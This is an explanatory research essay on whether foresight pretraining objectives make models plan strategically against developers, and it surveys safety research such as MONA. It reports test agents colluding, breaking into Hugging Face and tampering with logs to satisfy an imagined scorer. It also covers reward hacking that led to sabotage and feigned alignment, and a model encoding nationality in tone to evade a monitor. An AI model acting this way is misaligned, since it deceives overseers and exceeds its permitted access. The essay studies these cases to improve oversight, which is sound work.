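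The Sudoku score rose from 27.7% to 94.0% after reward training, but the table can't show how much diffusion pretraining contributed to that gain. Every row starts from the same pretrained model, and the Sudoku scores after reward training range from 32.1% to 94.9%, so the table shows how much the choice of reward method matters. Measuring the diffusion loss's contribution would require a comparison with an autoregressive model given the same data, size and reward training, which the table doesn't include.

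Reward training also produces large gains without a diffusion loss, as it did for Qwen on Countdown. We can't compare Qwen's 60% directly with LLaDA's 70.7%, because the models and test conditions differ. Sudoku is also a favourable task for a diffusion model like LLaDA. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) notes that diffusion models can excel at such puzzles but often lag on language tasks, including mathematical reasoning. LLaDA's starting score also depended heavily on how many tokens it had, since it solved only 5.7% of the Sudokus with 128. Some of the gain may come from learning to lay out an answer properly.

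### The missing comparison

The decisive experiment would train two base models with the same architecture, data and computing budget, one with next-token prediction and the other with a foresight objective, and then give both the same reward training. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment, though parts of it have been done separately. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two closely matched small models but doesn't report a reward stage. Its most relevant finding is that, in 1,000 generated samples, 93.4% of the diffusion model's openings were unique, against 3.3% of the autoregressive model's, though the diffusion model's text was less fluent. More varied attempts could help a model find a plan that works during reward training, or could waste samples.

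*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) studies a pretraining loss with later reinforcement learning in mind, on the grounds that pretraining determines which answers the model will try first. It changes how strongly the loss favours the true next token and penalizes the alternatives, but does not train the model to predict further ahead.

The closest experiment concerns multi-token prediction during reinforcement learning. *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually stop the multi-token prediction module's gradient from reaching the main network at this stage. The developers of GLM-5 and Composer-2 do this while continuing to train the module itself, so in these models the foresight objective can affect the main network only before reinforcement learning starts.

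The developers' reason is that leaving the connection in place makes the model worse. Let $g_R$ be the reward gradient and $g_M$ the gradient from the extra module, which enters with weight $\lambda$. For a step of size $\eta$, Wang, Chai and colleagues show that the module changes the guaranteed improvement in reward by

$$\eta\lambda(1-L\eta)\,\langle g_R,g_M\rangle-\frac{L\eta^2\lambda^2}{2}\,\|g_M\|^2$$

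where $L$ limits how sharply the reward can curve. The first part is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. The second part is always a cost. Reward training makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, whereas an ordinary prediction loss makes all of the sampled answers easier to predict. The two gradients are therefore unrelated on average, and only the cost remains.

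The researchers also trained the module on the reward objective, to teach it to predict the later tokens of successful answers specifically. This helped at first, but later in training the gradients stopped agreeing and the model fell behind, so the researchers made the weight depend on the measured agreement. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Extra module during reward training | MiMo-7B-RL | GLM-4.5-Air |
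| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient stopped | 58.9 | 65.9 |
| Ordinary prediction loss | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Reward objective, fixed weight | 57.4 | 64.4 |
| Reward objective, adjusted weight | 61.7 | 67.6 |

In the last row, reward directly shapes how the main network represents future tokens, which is fairly close to what worries the concerned side. This training adds 2.8 points for MiMo and 1.7 for GLM, and more than half of MiMo's gain comes from a single benchmark. But the experiment can't isolate the contribution of multi-token pretraining, because both models had already been through it. MiMo-7B-RL had also already been through reinforcement learning.

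A proper comparison should also include a next-token model trained on texts chosen for good planning. Gandhi and colleagues further pretrained Llama on mathematical web pages, selected and rewritten to emphasize the useful habits, and it then matched Qwen's improvement from reinforcement learning. If better data can do as much as a foresight loss, restricting only the loss would achieve little.

### Planning in writing

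Some researchers would expect the pretraining loss to matter little because models trained with reinforcement learning can plan in writing. Given enough tokens to reason, a model can try a step and backtrack if it fails, so it doesn't need to work out the whole path before writing its first token.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis compared planning done internally with planning written out. When models had to name the first step on a star graph immediately, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned at most five steps of lookahead. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, managed seven after seeing a few examples, with its hidden reasoning switched off. Models taught to trace the path backwards in writing solved graphs that required twenty steps, the most tested, after only 20 training updates.

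This favours the view that writing can replace internal lookahead, but there are reasons to doubt that it does so completely. The five-step limit was mainly on discovering lookahead during training, since models trained on five-step problems could handle up to eight steps in new ones, while models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never rose above chance. All the training used next-token prediction, and foresight objectives help networks discover lookahead on this same puzzle, so a different loss might raise the limit. A model that plans in writing also has to choose which branch to try first, and better internal forecasts could help it avoid many false starts.

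Reward may also weaken the connection between the written reasoning and the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a second model can work out the answer from the reasoning, and whether the reasoning influences the answer. It concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to ensure either. Gandhi and colleagues saw a milder change in Qwen. Early in training, it wrote remarks such as that a product was too high. Later, it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. It still wrote out its attempts, but apparently did some of the evaluation internally.

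### Rewarding thought about fixed text

Reinforcement pretraining falls between the two kinds of training. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, have a model write out some reasoning $c$ before it predicts the next token $v$ of an existing text, and reward it if the prediction is correct. With a reward of 1 or 0, the objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{(c,v)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid w_{<t})}\big[\mathbf{1}(v=w_t)\big]$$

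where the bracket equals 1 if $v$ is the true token $w_t$. The model samples its own reasoning, so the gradient reinforces thoughts for what follows from them. What follows, however, is only a better or worse guess at a token that the text has already settled. The reasoning has the same role as the extra digits after 55 in Oesterheld's example.

This objective changes the best prediction. If the reasoning can't settle whether A or B comes next, and A is correct 60% of the time, a model gets the highest average reward by always guessing A. If it instead sampled A with 60% probability and B with 40%, it would be correct only 52% of the time. The reward therefore favours overconfidence, but it doesn't favour B for having the more predictable continuation. A reward based on the log-probability of the true token wouldn't favour overconfidence either.

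Other researchers have varied what the model predicts and where the reward applies. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) rewards reasoning that predicts the next segment of a text, so it is also a foresight objective. *RLP* (2025) rewards reasoning before prediction on any text, without a separate program to check the answer. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) applies reward to a small set of selected tokens and ordinary next-token prediction to most of the others.

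These methods give the model practice at reasoning at length to reach a later result, and Dong and colleagues report that their version is a strong starting point for further reinforcement learning. Their method is therefore a more direct route from pretraining to rewarded planning than extra prediction heads, even though the texts stay fixed. If the texts didn't exist yet and people could read the reasoning, the incentive would extend to influencing the world, as in the bank forecast example.

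## When does better planning become strategic behaviour against developers' intentions?

A model behaves strategically towards its developers when it has a goal, forecasts how the people or programs overseeing it will respond, and chooses an action because of that forecast. If one of these parts is missing, unwanted behaviour needs another explanation. For example, an agent may delete failing tests because it was rewarded for doing so in training, without forecasting anyone's response. Another model may correctly predict that an auditor will read only the summary, and still write an honest report.

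We can write a strategic choice as

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(a,o)$$

where $a$ is an action, $o$ is the overseer's response, $P(o\mid a)$ is the model's forecast of that response, and $U(a,o)$ measures how well the result serves the goal. A foresight objective could improve $P$, since many training texts describe exams, audits and inspections. It doesn't set $U$, which has to come from reward, a prompt or imitated drives. Using the forecast to choose is a further step. Rewarding outcomes reinforces it directly, and software around the model can impose it.

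Suppose an agent passes 30% of its tasks when it works honestly. A forbidden shortcut passes 90% of the time if a program checks only the result, but 20% if a person also reads the record of the work. People read half the records. If the agent can't tell which half, it passes most often by always taking the shortcut. It then passes 55% of its tasks, and the reviewers see the shortcut in every record they read.

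Now suppose the agent can forecast exactly which records people will read. It works honestly on those tasks and takes the shortcut on the rest. Its overall pass rate is 60%, only five percentage points higher than before. It cheats half as often, but the reviewers never see it cheat. If the goal gave no credit for forbidden shortcuts, the agent would work honestly with either forecast.

As the example suggests, researchers can test for strategic behaviour by changing only what an agent is likely to believe about its overseer and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

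### Evidence that separates motive from ability

To find out where a harmful goal comes from, researchers need to compare models with similar abilities and different training. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compared models trained directly on task rewards, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human ratings. It looked for instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which are useful for almost any final aim. In one case, a model told to make money tried to replicate itself. He et al. expected direct task rewards to strengthen the tendency to pursue instrumental goals. But the models also differed in ability and in the rest of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

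Anthropic's study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) comes closer to holding ability fixed. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it on tasks where such cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and in unrelated situations it also attempted sabotage and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but no longer misbehaved in unrelated situations.

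Planning capability can hardly explain that difference, since the model learned to cheat in both cases. The prompts probably changed what the cheating implied about the character the model was playing. If so, rewarding the same behaviour in different contexts can lead to different motives.

### The scorer that OpenAI's agents imagined

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

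The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and was told that any other route would fail. The test's creators say roughly 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

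The transcripts contain all the parts of strategic behaviour. The agents' goal was a passing score, and they soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, so they spent days looking for ways to make their answers appear legitimate. Many joined the attack hoping to find out how the scorer worked.

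That forecast was wrong. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the answer it already had. The real scoring gave the agents no reason to attack Hugging Face, and it is hard to explain so much effort without the forecast. The error seems to have come from missing information rather than poor lookahead. The agents relied on the published paper about the test, and more practice at predicting later tokens wouldn't have told them that OpenAI had set up its scorer differently.

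Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. By this classification, 97 were interested in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60%. Roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't check these judgements closely. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and acknowledge that it may have described the attackers too charitably.

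The agents' strategy was also narrow. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in making small trial alterations. But they showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely about escaping human notice. This looks more like an intense effort to satisfy one imagined grader than a general plan to deceive OpenAI's staff.

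Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt because the results would help the others, so not every agent was simply maximizing its own score. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate in certain settings could explain why agents accepted assignments from each other. OpenAI has also reported that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May, so reward may already have reinforced the habit. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate either possibility because their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

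### When foresight restrains a model

Better forecasts can also make a model safer. An agent told not to disrupt anyone's work can comply only if it can predict which actions would be disruptive. Foresight training might therefore help a model notice harm early enough to avoid it. If the agents had understood the scorer better, they would not have had their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. They would probably still have submitted illegitimate answers, but they would have done far less damage.

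The transcripts contain a few cases of restraint. One agent gained the power to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but did not use it because of the ethical risk, although it continued with other parts of the attack. Another asked the other agents for consent to e-mail the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be manipulative. A third gave up a plan to interfere with the scorer out of self-interest, estimating that the plan had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its own attempt.

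However, ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but one of them still reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That agent had already seen the problem without a better forecast. A more accurate $P$ helps a model avoid harm only if $U$ penalizes harm, and foresight training doesn't add that penalty. Such training is most useful for safety in a model whose $U$ already gives weight to avoiding harm and following instructions.

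### Why no case can be credited to a foresight objective

About 95% of the agents in the incident ran on an internal research model. OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained and used this model, so we don't know whether its pretraining included a foresight objective. Even if it did, we have no matched model trained without one to compare it with. The Anthropic study and the comparison by He and colleagues don't vary the pretraining loss either.

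According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. That could help locate the source of the goal, but it would reveal little about the pretraining loss. To measure the loss's contribution, researchers could vary the evidence that two such matched models get about their grader after reward training. Suppose both models cheat equally often when given clear evidence that nobody will check, but the foresight-trained one is better at avoiding cheating in cases that someone will check. This would suggest that foresight training had improved the strategy without strengthening the motive. If the foresight-trained model cheated more often even with clear evidence that nobody would check, the loss might have affected the motive too, though researchers would first have to rule out that the model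 was just better at cheating.

### Shortening the reach of reward

Developers might be able to keep a model's planning capability and give it less incentive to plan against them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to do this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximizes its present reward plus the rewards it can expect later:

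$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

The factor $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. MONA removes the sum and adds an overseer's judgement:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. After the agent finishes, the software splits the task into single steps and updates the agent on each step using only that step's reward. The agent can still plan far ahead, but training reinforces a long plan only if the overseer can see why the current step is good.

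One of their experiments used invented loan applications. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it after seeing only its own summary. A second model monitored the summary and penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The experimenters had constructed the data so that the correct decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow, meaning income minus expenses, only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was

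$$0.7\times1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

Let $r_1$ be the reward for the summary and $r_2$ the reward for the decision. If we ignore discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning follows

$$(r_1+r_2)\,\nabla\ln\pi(\text{summary})+r_2\,\nabla\ln\pi(\text{decision})$$

while MONA follows

$$r_1\,\nabla\ln\pi(\text{summary})+r_2\,\nabla\ln\pi(\text{decision})$$

Both methods use the same rewards. They differ only in whether a successful decision also reinforces the summary that made it possible.

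With ordinary reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.4 while the monitor's penalties stayed close to zero. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the experimenters changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described the same figures as leaving very little disposable income. Changing nationality across the applications sharply reduced the model's reward, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model's reward was about 0.4, and the same change hardly affected it.

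An accident in one run casts doubt on whether this apparent strategy for deceiving the monitor really is one. The experimenters reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still kept nationality out of the text and encoded it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think it already tended to avoid the subject before this training. Reward clearly taught the model to pass the information on, but the model may have used tone without predicting that the monitor would penalise an open mention.

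Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether MONA can remove a harmful strategy that an agent already knows. In a small grid world, the agent is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects this, but an agent that obstructs the camera can push in a second block for a second reward. The researchers started with an agent that always obstructed the camera. MONA training made it abandon this strategy for the intended behaviour, so the method changes which strategies training reinforces, in addition to keeping agents from discovering bad ones.

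### What MONA leaves unsolved

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, MONA gives the agent no incentive to control later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's current approval, for instance by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. Foresight training could make this worse, because a model that forecasts the overseer's judgement more accurately can also find more persuasive arguments. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that just returns a test's expected answers.

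The approval must not depend on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the software used the result as the approval. The model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality. Prediction markets could cause a similar problem, since traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on a high reward, which could lead the overseer to approve the summary.

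MONA can also make an agent perform worse. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, experts at first took one of its best moves for a blunder. An overseer who shared their view wouldn't have approved the move, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. MONA also doesn't remove motives the model already has from imitation or earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they expected that developers could detect and correct those systems' cheating. The attack on Hugging Face eighteen months later gives some reason to doubt that expectation.

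*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested how well a learned overseer could provide the approval. It first used data released with the original work to confirm that agents cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and in none under MONA with perfect approval. With the best learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. These were small pilot runs, and more training might raise the success rate. For now, the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the method can keep an agent both capable and honest, because this agent rarely completed the task as intended.

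### Plans that people cannot read

Wijk and colleagues could investigate the agents' motives because the agents had written down much of their reasoning. With only records of actions, they could still have found the break-in and the attempts to alter transcripts, but they would have found it much harder to establish that a mistaken idea about the scorer led to them. If models did the same planning in hidden states, investigators would lose some of this evidence.

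Among the foresight objectives, latent lookahead raises the problem of inspecting a model's plans most directly, because its hidden steps stay in use after training. Noci and colleagues report that they could interpret these steps as combinations of several possible states. Each step is also trained to predict a true token, so researchers can convert its hidden state into a list of likely tokens. That list may be informative enough for a Sudoku cell, but if the plan is about a grader, it might not show what the model expected the grader to do or why it preferred one action.

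Written reasoning also has limits. In the loan experiment, the monitor had access to everything the model wrote but didn't detect the code in its tone. Wijk and colleagues found many of the agents' notes hard to understand without a lot of context, and had to rely on AI agents to search the transcripts. But they could quote the agents' reasoning, compare it with the agents' actions, and correct some mistakes in the AI analysis. Researchers don't yet have an equally direct way to check an interpretation of hidden states.

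Latent lookahead would be harder to monitor if developers later trained the model on rewards for final answers and dropped the token targets. The reward would not require each hidden step to match a readable token, so training could turn those steps into whatever encoding best helped the model earn reward. Developers could keep the token targets during reward training, but they would still need to test whether the decoded tokens reflect the computation that determines the model's choice.
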